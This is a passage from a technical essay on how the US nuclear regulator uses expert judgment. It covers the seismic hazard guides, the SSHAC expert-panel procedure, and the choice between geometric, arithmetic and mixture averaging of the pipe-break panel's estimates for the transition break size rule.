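In 1997 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.165, which also relied on medians. For 29 existing eastern sites, the staff calculated how often shaking would exceed the safe-shutdown earthquake, the level of shaking after which a plant must still be able to shut down safely. On the median curves, the typical frequency was 10⁻⁵ a year. The designer of a new plant would use either Livermore's or EPRI's median curves to find the level of shaking exceeded that often at the new site, and design for it.

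An error shared by all the sites largely cancels under this rule. If a new ground-motion model doubles the estimated frequency at every site, the frequency for the 29 existing plants doubles too, and the new plant's design stays the same. But this works only if the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) updates the reference value, and it doesn't establish whether the existing plants are safe enough. In 2004 the NRC learned from preliminary Geological Survey results that the reference value had risen to about 6 or 7 × 10⁻⁵, mainly because of newer ground-motion models. The staff could keep 10⁻⁵ and require new plants to be much stronger than old ones, or raise the number and accept more frequent shaking than the guide had originally implied. The change is also a reason for caution about the earlier agreement on medians, since both groups may have relied on ground-motion models with similar errors.

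Regulatory Guide 1.208, issued in 2007, uses the mean hazard and an absolute target. It aims for a mean frequency of about 10⁻⁵ a year at which structures begin to deform significantly and permanently. Designers start with the shaking that has a mean frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year and multiply it by

the larger of 1 and 0.6 × R^0.8

where R is the shaking at 10⁻⁵ a year divided by the shaking at 10⁻⁴. Suppose that two sites both have shaking of 0.2g at 10⁻⁴ a year. At 10⁻⁵ a year, one has 0.4g and the other 0.6g. The design levels are then about 0.21g and 0.29g. The second site needs more strength because rarer earthquakes there are much more severe.

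The change to means makes the design sensitive to the upper tail, the part Livermore and EPRI had disagreed about. McGuire had argued against merging chance and lack of knowledge into one mean, because estimates change as knowledge grows and decision-makers should allow for that. His objection has some merit, but a median reflects even less of what experts don't know. The NRC's choice is defensible if the tails of the experts' distributions are credible, and the agency had by then adopted a procedure meant to make them credible.

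### The SSHAC process

In 1993 the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), chaired by Robert Budnitz, who had also worked on the Lewis committee's review of WASH-1400. The sponsors first wanted the seven members to reconcile the two studies, but the members decided that better guidance for future studies would be more useful. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997) concluded that differences between such studies came mainly from procedure. It said a study should represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold if they had all seen the same evidence, and the weight each view deserved.

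The procedure separated roles that earlier studies had confused. A proponent argues for a particular model. An evaluator weighs all the competing models, including their own. A resource expert supplies knowledge of a dataset or site, perhaps from mapping a nearby fault. An integrator builds the final distribution and is responsible for it. One person may play several roles, but has to stop arguing for a model before evaluating it.

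The process has four levels, which sponsors choose according to how disputed and important a question is and how much they can spend.

| Level | How the work is done | Who forms the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator reviews the literature | Integrator |
| 2 | The integrator also questions proponents and resource experts | Integrator |
| 3 | Proponents and resource experts also debate in workshops | Integrator |
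| 4 | Evaluators on a panel give their own distributions | Panel, led by a facilitator who integrates the results |

A study can use different levels for different questions. In an example from Budnitz and colleagues, engineers are assessing a large bridge in Illinois, and a geologist claims that traces in nearby sediments show big earthquakes every 250 to 500 years. The sponsor could hold Level 3 workshops on that claim and study everything else at Level 1.

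At Level 4, panelists first give their own estimates and uncertainties, then estimate what the whole informed community would conclude. A panelist can defend an estimate while admitting that most colleagues would give a higher one. The committee did not expect panelists to agree on the science. In its trial workshops, experts disagreed about which single ground-motion model to use, but when asked to weight all the models, they gave weights similar to each other's.

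### Handling another expert 5

Budnitz and colleagues preferred to weight experts equally, provided that the experts had seen the same evidence and were acting as evaluators. But they allowed the integrator to reduce the weight of an outlier, an expert whose estimate is far from the others and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. An expert on a panel of five normally has a weight of one-fifth. Budnitz and colleagues argued that if only one specialist in a hundred would hold that expert's view, the weight should be closer to one-hundredth.

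Suppose that four experts estimate a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year and a fifth estimates 10⁻². Their equally weighted mean is 2 × 10⁻³. Reducing the fifth expert's weight from one-fifth to one-hundredth lowers the mean to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If the fifth expert had estimated 10⁻⁸, the same reduction would raise the mean only from 8 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.9 × 10⁻⁶.

The committee saw no need to spend effort on an outlier who hardly affects the result, so integrators will mostly use this power against high estimates. Over many studies, that would lower mean hazards, which would be an improvement if high outliers are usually mistaken. But in a field with few large earthquakes, the number of people who share a view is poor evidence of whether it is right. The requirement that the outlier also lack good evidence is therefore essential, and the outlier's colleagues on the panel should not be the only judges of whether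 it is met. Budnitz and colleagues wanted the expert to have every opportunity to make the case to the peer reviewers as well.

### From evaluation to a logic tree

*Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (Kammerer and Ake, 2012) drew on fifteen years of experience with the process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) is the current guidance, and following it is an accepted way to carry out the hazard analysis in Regulatory Guide 1.208. The stated aim is now to capture the "center, body, and range" of technically defensible interpretations, meaning the middle of the distribution, its shape where most of the probability lies, and its tails. This shifts attention from how many specialists hold a view to whether they can defend it.

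A Level 3 team starts with evaluation, in which it considers the data, models and methods that the wider technical community has proposed. At the first workshop, the team identifies the important questions and the available data, and at the second it hears from proponents of rival models. In the next stage, integration, the team builds its own model and presents it at a third workshop, with calculations showing which assumptions affect the hazard most. Hearing about the alternatives before weighting them makes it harder for the team to settle on a favourite early and look only for evidence that supports it.

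The team usually expresses its conclusions as a logic tree. Each fork is a question, each branch is a possible answer, and the team assigns weights that add up to 1 to the branches at each fork. In the following example, the team assigns weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two ground-motion models, and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two values for the size of the largest possible earthquake.

| Ground-motion model | Largest magnitude | Combined weight | Frequency of shaking above 0.2g |
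|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.5 | 0.42 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A | 7.5 | 0.18 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| B | 6.5 | 0.28 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| B | 7.5 | 0.12 | 12 × 10⁻⁵ |

The median is 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. The last path has 12% of the weight but contributes 41% of the mean, so the team would have to justify it with particular care. Real trees are much larger. Ten questions with three answers each give 59,049 paths, and the current guidance includes advice on keeping trees manageable.

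Participatory peer reviewers follow the work from the beginning, so they can point out after the first workshop that the team has overlooked a whole group of models. If reviewers find this only at the end of a study, there may be no time or money left to include the missing models. Participatory reviewers comment on both the science and the procedure, but do not write the model.

### Two studies that used the process

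The sponsors of the rival studies later paid for one together. Between April 2008 and December 2011, the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI developed a joint model of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States. They used Level 3, according to EPRI's account of the project, and drew on an earthquake catalogue covering 1568 to 2008. Power Magazine reported that the NRC expected the new model to predict more frequent shaking than earlier ones, so the cooperation did not simply produce a lower estimate that suited the industry. The joint model also gave plant owners and the regulator the same starting point, which the separate Livermore and EPRI studies had never done.

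Switzerland used Level 4 for PEGASOS, a study of earthquake hazard at its four nuclear plant sites, completed in 2004. Four teams assessed earthquake sources, five experts assessed ground motion, and four assessed the effect of local soil. PEGASOS estimated a considerably higher hazard than earlier Swiss studies had. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at the Gösgen plant, argued in 2005 that the method of collecting and combining expert opinions had exaggerated the uncertainty, and that the results conflicted with the historical record. His employer had a financial interest in a lower estimate, but the objection deserved an answer on its merits. Several PEGASOS participants replied that his comparison with the record was unsound.

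The plant owners then funded a refinement project, with new soil measurements and newer ground-motion models. The Swiss regulator adopted only some of the project's results. In 2016 it set hazard values that combined the project's work on ground motion and soil with an earthquake-source model from the Swiss Seismological Service. Even the most elaborate level of the process had not ended the dispute, so the regulator had to decide which parts to trust.

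### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is the time and money required. A Level 4 study needs a panel, several workshops and repeated interviews, and the joint American model took more than three and a half years even at Level 3. Budnitz and colleagues replied that most questions do not need a panel. For a Level 1 study, they suggested spending 10% to 20% of the effort on peer review. The National Research Council's panel noted, however, that the needs of very large and costly facilities had strongly influenced their advice. An owner of a smaller facility who copied the nuclear procedure could easily spend more on the estimate than the decision justified.

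A second worry is that evaluators start from published models, which may share data and assumptions. Workshops can show that two models differ, but not that both are wrong in the same direction. The team may widen its distribution or build new models, and the current guidance also covers cognitive bias, but these measures help only if someone recognises the shared assumption. The rise in the reference value for the 29 sites shows how much a new generation of ground-motion models can change results that earlier groups had agreed on.

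Experts may also become defenders of the group's result. The committee wanted panelists to endorse the final distribution, and allowed the facilitator to remove an expert who insisted on a single model. After one trial workshop, a participant found it "astonishing how much everyone now agrees." The discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings, as the committee believed, or people may have tired of disagreeing. The committee's safeguards were to record each expert's own estimate and to avoid making scientific consensus a goal. The record lets outsiders see whether the panel's range narrowed during discussion and what reasons people gave.

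Participatory reviewers face similar pressure because they helped shape the work they later endorse. Budnitz and colleagues admitted that such reviewers lose some independence. The National Research Council's panel had the same concern about its own independence when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked it to comment on SSHAC's work in progress, and it kept its distance from the committee. For an important study, a regulator could add a second review by people who had no part in the first.

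Peer review also misses mistakes. EPRI describes participatory review as fundamental to quality in its documentation of the joint model, yet in 2015 it had to correct an error in the largest magnitudes assigned to eight source zones. *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* (Chandrasekhar, Montaldo Falero and Youngs, 2026) has since added post-2008 earthquakes to the catalogue. The estimated largest magnitude fell slightly for many zones, and the hazard at three example sites generally fell a little at low frequencies.

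The small change suggests that the model is stable, which was one of the committee's goals, but it is much weaker evidence that the model is correct. Many of the added earthquakes happened in Texas and Oklahoma and probably resulted from human activity, and less than two decades of records provide little information about shaking expected once in ten thousand years. Without waiting for an earthquake, researchers could also test whether a panel represents its profession by giving the same evidence to a second, independently chosen panel and comparing the distributions. If the two differed as much as Livermore and EPRI had, the procedure would have failed at its aim.

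## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

Better questions and workshops can narrow experts' disagreements, but regulators usually have to act before they are fully resolved. A PRA uses one distribution for each initiating event, so analysts have to combine the experts' answers. If the answers are close together, the method of combining them hardly matters. On the pipe-break panel, the answers were so far apart that the group results depended more on the method of averaging than on any other choice the NRC tested.

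### Three ways to average

Suppose that n experts give the frequencies x₁ to xₙ. Analysts can take either of two averages:

arithmetic mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

geometric mean = (x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging the logarithms and converting the result back. The third method combines whole distributions. If Fᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i assigns to the frequency being below x, the mixture distribution is

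G(x) = [F₁(x) + F₂(x) + … + Fₙ(x)] / n

The mean of the mixture is the arithmetic mean of the experts' means. Analysts have to read its percentiles off the combined curve, because they are not averages of the experts' percentiles.

The geometric mean and the mixture method treat disagreement differently. To justify the geometric mean, the NRC assumed that each panelist's estimate equals the true value multiplied by a random error, and that the panel is not biased high or low overall. Under these assumptions, disagreement is like the scatter in repeated measurements, and asking more experts reduces its effect. Analysts who use the mixture method assume that the panel is a random sample of all specialists, and they estimate the average of the distributions that all those specialists would give. They treat disagreement as part of the uncertainty about the frequency, which remains no matter how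 many experts they ask.

### Four experts and one limit

Four experts give mean frequencies of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴ a year for a pipe break, and the regulator's limit is 10⁻⁵.

geometric mean = 10^[(−8 − 7 − 6 − 4)/4] = 10^(−6.25) = 5.6 × 10⁻⁷

arithmetic mean = (10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴)/4 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵

The geometric mean passes easily. The arithmetic mean fails only because of one expert's estimate, the highest. Without that estimate, it drops to 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ and passes too.

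The geometric mean is less sensitive than the arithmetic mean to a high estimate. With the other three estimates unchanged, it would exceed the limit only if the fourth expert expected more than ten breaks a year, which no reactor operator could have overlooked. Its weakness is its sensitivity to very low estimates. If the first expert said 10⁻²⁰ instead of 10⁻⁸, the geometric mean would fall a thousandfold, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change.

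To calculate the mixture, analysts also need each expert's uncertainty. The next table assumes that all four distributions are lognormal with an error factor of 10. Each entry in the first two rows is the average of the experts' values for that column.

| Method | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Arithmetic | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
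| Mixture | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The geometric results have a 95th percentile ten times the median, just as each expert's distribution does. Anyone who saw only that row would think the four experts agreed. In the mixture, the 95th percentile is about a thousand times the median, and the frequency has a 21% probability of exceeding the limit, nearly all of which comes from the fourth expert.

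### What the averages did to the pipe-break results

The NRC recalculated the panel's results with all three methods. The table shows how many times higher or lower the results from the other two methods were than the geometric results, before any correction for overconfidence. The arithmetic and mixture means are the same, so one column of means covers both.

| Opening | Mean: arithmetic or mixture | 95th percentile: arithmetic | 95th percentile: mixture | Median: mixture |
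|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Boiling-water reactors** | | | | |
| ½ inch | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 1⅞ inches | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 3¼ inches | 14 | 16 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 7 inches | 41 | 47 | 30 | 0.6 |
| 18 inches | 4.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 41 inches | 8.6 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| **Pressurized-water reactors** | | | | |
| ½ inch | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1⅝ inches | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 inches | 5.2 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
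| 7 inches | 6.3 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 14 inches | 11 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 1.5 |
| 31 inches | 26 | 20 | 42 | 1.4 |

The mixture medians stay close to those from geometric averaging, but the mixture means and upper percentiles are much higher, much as in the dispute between Livermore and EPRI. Arithmetic averaging raises the medians too. For a seven-inch opening in a boiling-water reactor, the arithmetic mean of the panelists' medians is 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year and the geometric mean is 2.2 × 10⁻⁶. For the smallest breaks, where panelists could draw on plant records, the methods give nearly the same results. For the largest break in a pressurized-water reactor, even after the correction for overconfidence, the arithmetic mean is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year, about fifty times the geometric mean of 2.9 × 10⁻⁸.

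One or two panelists account for the largest ratios. The factor of 41 comes from a panelist, identified only as C, who thought stress corrosion could make a large recirculation pipe fail and that the failure would immediately produce a large opening. C's estimate for a seven-inch opening was about a hundred times higher than the others'. The arithmetic mean of the eight panelists' estimates for boiling-water reactors was 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, so C's figure must have been about 2 × 10⁻³ a year, or one break in 500 reactor-years. The operating record does not rule this out, because at that frequency US boiling-water reactors would have had about a one-in-three chance of running from 1988 to 2007 without such a break.

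For the largest breaks in pressurized-water reactors, two panelists raised the arithmetic mean in different ways. Panelist A gave much higher medians than the rest. Panelist C's medians were in line with the group's, but C was much less certain, and for a given median, a wider lognormal distribution has a higher mean. Suppose two experts both give a median of 10⁻⁸, one with an error factor of 10 and the other with an error factor of 1,000. The first expert's mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁸. The second's is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, even if analysts cut off the distribution at the 99.9th percentile, as the NRC did. The less certain expert would therefore have about 500 times as much influence on an arithmetic mean.

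These differences affected the rule the NRC was writing, which would have set the pipe size above which plants could use less conservative analysis. The staff started from the break size with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. At a meeting recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability and PRA Subcommittee* (2007), Steve Dinsmore of the agency's reactor regulation office put this size for pressurized-water reactors at about four inches with the geometric mean and about ten with the arithmetic mean. For what were evidently boiling-water reactors, he gave six and 14 inches. In figures published the next year, the arithmetic mean for pressurized-water reactors reaches 10⁻⁵ at just under seven inches, so the gap between the two means is smaller than he suggested. The subcommittee's chairman, George Apostolakis, recalled that some groups of plant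 owners had argued for the lower numbers.

### Whether to recommend one set of results

In 2004 a draft of the pipe-break report gave the geometric results as a baseline but did not say which results to use. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards objected that this put an "extraordinary burden" on users, most of whom know little about combining expert opinions. It asked for a single distribution representing what the expert community knew. It also noted that the NRC's earlier study of severe accidents at five plants and the large seismic studies had averaged the experts' whole distributions, whereas the draft averaged their percentiles one at a time.

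In its final report of 2008, the NRC called the geometric results a reasonable representation of the panel's knowledge but still declined to recommend one set for all uses. It acknowledged the burden this placed on users, but replied that they were in the best position to judge what suited their purpose. When NRC staff chose a break size for the proposed rule, they considered all the results.

Most users, however, will probably take the main table, which gives geometric means. Eide and colleagues used it to estimate pipe-break frequencies for the NRC's own plant risk models, because those models use central estimates for important inputs. For breaks wider than five inches in boiling-water reactors, they interpolated a frequency of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per year of operation. The same interpolation using the arithmetic means gives about 3 × 10⁻⁴, some twenty times higher. If one in a hundred such breaks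 led to core damage, they would add 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the core damage frequency using the first figure and 3 × 10⁻⁶ using the second.

### Arguments for the geometric mean

The NRC wanted an estimate near the middle of the panel's answers. The geometric mean gave one in most cases, usually within a factor of two of the panel's median. The arithmetic mean mostly reflected the highest one or two answers, so the NRC argued that it could not fairly be called a group estimate. According to the NRC transcript, some panelists vehemently opposed the arithmetic mean for the same reason. Many had also objected to the median because it doesn't reflect how far above or below the middle an estimate lies.

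Lee Abramson, one of the report's authors, said that he would generally recommend the median but that the geometric mean happened to work well for these data. With an even number of experts, the median is the average of the middle two estimates, so analysts still have to choose which kind of average to use. In the four-expert example, the geometric mean of the middle two is 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ and the arithmetic mean is 5.5 × 10⁻⁷.

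The geometric mean resists high outliers much better than low ones. Dennis Bley, a member of the subcommittee, pointed out that a single very low estimate can pull it below every other expert's answer. The panel's estimates for the largest opening in a boiling-water reactor showed a similar effect. Two panelists' means were about a hundred times lower than the rest, and the geometric mean fell to a fifth of the panel's median.

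The NRC had asked two outside reviewers to examine the draft, and they did not agree on how to combine the estimates. One of them, Alan Brothers of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, defended the geometric mean. Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, added one outlier to five estimates close to 10⁻⁶:

| Sixth estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
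|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |

The geometric mean stays closer to the majority of estimates when the outlier is high, and the arithmetic mean stays closer when it is low. Most of the panel's outliers were high, so Brothers judged the geometric mean a reasonable compromise. The review also noted that the geometric mean would avoid needless costs if the high outlier was an anomaly, but the panel could not settle whether it was. If the outlier is right, using the geometric mean saves money by leaving out protection that the plant needs.

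The geometric mean of the four experts' estimates is 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is below the limit of 10⁻⁵. But the NRC's formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and the upper end is about thirty times the limit. Even if disagreement is treated as noise, as the NRC's method does, four estimates this far apart are not enough to show that the frequency is below the limit.

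### Arguments for the arithmetic mean

The argument for the arithmetic mean starts from probability theory. Suppose that one of the experts is right, and that expert i is right with probability wᵢ. Then

expected frequency = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With equal probabilities, this is the arithmetic mean, however far apart the estimates are. A hundred reactors that each run for forty years accumulate 4,000 reactor-years. If the fourth expert is right, they will have 0.4 breaks on average. A one-in-four chance of that contributes 0.1 expected breaks, even if the other three experts' frequencies are practically zero. With the geometric mean, the expected number would be 0.002. An insurer who used it to set premiums would charge about a fiftieth of the expected cost.

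Arithmetic means also add up correctly, which matters because a PRA is mostly a sum. Suppose that two experts disagree about which of two pipes is dangerous:

| | Pipe A | Pipe B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Second expert | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Geometric mean | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ if added, 10⁻⁴ if taken from the totals |
| Arithmetic mean | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |

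Both experts expect a break somewhere once in 10,000 years. If analysts take the geometric mean for each pipe and then add, their total is one-fiftieth of what both experts gave. The NRC mostly avoided this problem by calculating each panelist's total before averaging. When it averaged pipes and other components separately, the results usually changed by less than a factor of two. But users of its results still add the group's pipe-break frequency to other frequencies in a PRA.

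Treating wᵢ as the probability that expert i is right is the weak point of the arithmetic mean, because all the experts may be wrong. The true frequency may lie between their estimates or outside their range. Mixing the experts' whole distributions partly deals with this, since each expert also assigns some probability to other values. The other justification for the mean treats the experts as a random sample of their profession, but the NRC chose the panel for variety. A view held by one panelist in eight may therefore be much rarer, or much more common, in the profession.

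The geometric mean estimates the middle of expert opinion, while the arithmetic mean estimates how often the event will happen, given the probability that each expert is right. The NRC compares mean frequencies with its limits, and in this case the Commission had suggested a break size with a mean frequency of 10⁻⁵. The arithmetic mean is in principle better for that comparison, because a geometric mean of eight experts' means is not, in general, the mean of any distribution that the experts or the agency hold. In practice the choice is less clear, because the reliability of the arithmetic mean depends on how well the highest expert estimate is weighted.

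### Equal weights and shared evidence

Brothers doubted that the panelists' expertise was equally relevant to every question, and considered this a reason not to use the arithmetic mean. At the 2007 meeting, Apostolakis pointed out that the geometric mean has the same problem, because it gives equal weight to the logarithms of the estimates. Abramson first denied making any such assumption. He said the geometric mean was based on the observation that the middle of a group tends to be near the truth, and that he knew of no theory behind it. He then agreed that taking the geometric mean was mathematically equivalent to averaging the logarithms with equal weights.

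Analysts can calculate how much the weights matter. In the four-expert example, suppose the fourth expert has weight w and the other three share the rest equally. The arithmetic mean exceeds the limit if w is above about 10%, and the geometric mean does so if w is above two-thirds. A regulator using the arithmetic mean therefore only needs to judge whether the fourth expert's weight should be above or below about 10%. Cooke's test questions, the expert's reasons, and a survey of how many other specialists share the view could all inform that judgment.

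Experts who rely on the same evidence should get less combined weight than the same number of independent experts. If the three experts with the lower estimates all used the same fracture model, and analysts treat them as one expert, the fourth expert's weight rises to one-half. The arithmetic mean then doubles to 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the geometric mean rises nearly sixfold to 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.

When experts have independent evidence, their combined estimate can fall outside the range of their individual estimates. Brothers cites an example by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler in which people start out thinking there is a 50% chance of rain, and then every forecaster they ask gives a 55% chance. If two forecasters have independent evidence, the combined probability is 60%, and with ten it is about 90%. If all ten looked at the same weather map, it stays at 55%. The arithmetic and geometric means always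 fall within the range of the estimates, so both would give 55% in every case. For pipe breaks, several experts with separate reasons for optimism could justify a lower frequency than any of them gave, and several with separate reasons for concern could justify a higher one. To make such an adjustment, analysts would need to know how much of the evidence the experts share, which is very hard to measure.

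Winkler concluded from such cases that the search for one objective method is futile, and Brothers agreed. That seems right, but it leaves regulators free to choose a method after seeing which one gives a convenient answer. They can prevent this by deciding in advance to calculate all three.

### Reporting all three results

A workable rule is to report the geometric mean, the arithmetic mean and the mixture distribution, and to treat the decision as unresolved by the panel if it depends on which of them is used. The mixture's mean equals the arithmetic mean, but the mixture also gives the probability that the frequency is above the limit.

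In the four-expert example, the decision is unresolved. For the pipe-break panel, the rule gives a clear result more often than the large ratios might suggest. The next table compares its final figures, corrected for overconfidence, with a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year on the mean:

| Opening | Geometric mean | Arithmetic or mixture mean | Mixture 95th percentile | Result for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
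| **Boiling-water reactors** | | | | |
| 3¼ inches | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | above the limit |
| 7 inches | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | unresolved |
| 18 inches | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | below the limit |
| **Pressurized-water reactors** | | | | |
| 3 inches | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | above the limit |
| 7 inches | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | below the limit, narrowly |
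| 14 inches | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | below the limit |

Only the seven-inch opening in a boiling-water reactor is unresolved, and the result there depends on C's view that a stress corrosion crack in a recirculation pipe could lead directly to a large break. The regulator can ask metallurgists for evidence on that question or leave a margin in case C is right. If the regulator required 95% confidence that the frequency is below the limit, instead of a mean below the limit, this opening would fail with all three methods. The unresolved cases would then be the 18-inch opening in a boiling-water reactor and the seven-inch opening in a pressurized-water reactor.

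The rule gives a single expert considerable power. On a panel of eight, anyone who gives a mean above 8 × 10⁻⁵ pushes the arithmetic mean over 10⁻⁵, whatever the others say. An expert could use this to block a decision, so the regulator should publish the reasons for any estimate that changes the result and have people outside the panel review them.

Agreement between the three methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in the panel's shared base cases would affect all three results.

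## Adding margin and deciding which events the plant must withstand

After the pipe-break panel reported, the NRC's staff had to turn its figures into a single pipe size for a regulation. The proposed rule, 10 CFR 50.46a, would have used this size, called the transition break size, to divide pipe breaks into two groups. Plants would still have had to withstand the smaller breaks under conservative rules, but their owners could have analysed the larger ones with more realistic assumptions. The rule would have relaxed a requirement that engineers set in the 1960s without estimating a frequency.

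### The largest pipe as an upper bound

Engineers who cannot say how often an event happens can still design for the worst one they consider credible, an approach called bounding. According to the NRC's 2005 version of the proposed rule, the first commercial plants had containment buildings designed to hold the water and steam from a complete break of the largest coolant pipe, but the regulator did not require high-capacity pumps to refill the reactor. In 1966, reviewers looking at larger designs realised that a melted core might get through the containment floor. A task force concluded the next year that large plants needed more reliable emergency cooling, and the regulator required this cooling to handle a break of the largest pipe. The cooling must work even if the plant loses outside power and one more component fails.

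Regulators could write this requirement without agreeing on how often large pipes break, which is the main attraction of a bound. They still had to decide which accidents were credible. The reactor vessel could in principle rupture and leave a larger opening than any pipe break would, but the emergency cooling system is not required to handle that. Regulators rely on the quality of the vessel and on inspections to make a rupture improbable enough to leave out, so the bound includes an unstated estimate of frequency. The NRC acknowledged that its older rules contain such "implied elements of probability".

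Designers used a similar method for earthquakes. They took the largest historical earthquake in a geological region and assumed that it could happen again at the point in the region nearest to the plant. Where geologists drew the region's boundary therefore determined whether a plant in Virginia had to allow for a repeat of the 1886 Charleston earthquake. When the Geological Survey's 1982 advice cast doubt on that boundary, the NRC had no estimate of earthquake frequency to use instead until Livermore and EPRI each produced one.

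### Margins on top of margins

Choosing a severe event is only the first conservative step. In 1974 the regulator also prescribed how to calculate whether the emergency cooling would work, and required pessimistic assumptions about the physics where data were poor. The regulator and the industry then spent more than a decade researching how much margin these assumptions had created. In 1988 the NRC began to accept realistic calculations instead, if owners quantified the uncertainties and showed a high probability of meeting the limits.

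A simple calculation shows why the size of the margin was so hard to see. Suppose a result is the product of four uncertain quantities, each with an error factor of 3, and a careful analyst uses the 95th percentile for each.

| | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|
| Analyst's result, 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 81 |
| True 95th percentile of the product | 9 |

The analyst used a 95th-percentile value at each step, but the result is at about the 99.95th percentile of the product. The chance of exceeding it is about one in 2,000.

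Now suppose the analyst misjudged one of the four quantities, and its error factor is really 100. The 95th percentile of the product rises to about 146 times the median, and the analyst's 81 falls to the 93rd percentile. The excess caution about three well-understood quantities did not make up for overconfidence about the fourth. A regulator who receives only the 81 can't tell which situation applies. If the analyst uses realistic values and adds one margin at the end, the regulator can at least see how large the margin is and argue about it.

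Conservatism can also reduce safety. The NRC warned in 2005 that making plants withstand very unlikely breaks under pessimistic assumptions takes attention and resources away from more likely accidents. For example, emergency diesel generators have to start and take up load within seconds to deal with a sudden break of the largest pipe. These fast starts wear the engines, which the plant also needs for ordinary power failures, which are far more common. With a smaller design break, owners could have let some diesels start more slowly, or adjusted pumps and sprays to suit small breaks, and the NRC expected such changes to improve safety in some cases. Owners could also have used the freed margin to run the reactor at higher power, which the NRC expected to increase risk.

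### From a frequency to a pipe size

The Commission suggested a cut-off frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year. The Westinghouse Owners Group, which represented owners of pressurized-water reactors, took this to mean a break three or four inches across, the size analysts get from the panel's results if they use the geometric mean of the panelists' mean frequencies. In its 2009 version of the rule, the NRC explains how it arrived at a much larger break size.

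| Basis | Pressurized-water reactors | Boiling-water reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean frequency of 10⁻⁵, geometric averaging | 3–4 inches | about 6 inches |
| 95th percentile of 10⁻⁵, geometric averaging | about 6 inches | about 13 inches |
| 95th percentile of 10⁻⁵, arithmetic averaging | about 10 inches | about 20 inches |
| Pipe the NRC chose, nominal size | 12–14 inches | 18–24 inches |

The 6-inch figure for boiling-water reactors is an interpolation from the panel's published results. The others are the industry's and the NRC's.

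The staff first replaced the mean with the 95th percentile to allow for the panelists' uncertainty. They then compared the two ways of averaging to allow for the panelists' disagreement. Finally, they looked for a real pipe of about the size they had reached. In a pressurized-water reactor, this was the largest pipe attached to the main coolant loop, usually the one leading to the pressurizer. Its inside diameter is 10.1 to 11.2 inches, close to the size given by the arithmetic average. In a boiling-water reactor, it was the larger of the feedwater pipes and the pipes used to remove leftover heat after shutdown.

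Basing the limit on a real pipe makes physical sense. An 11-inch opening is more likely to come from an 11-inch pipe snapping than from a hole of that size in a much wider pipe, so breaks larger than the largest attached pipe should be noticeably less frequent. This choice also fitted the limit to each plant's design, and the staff did not have to defend an exact number of inches.

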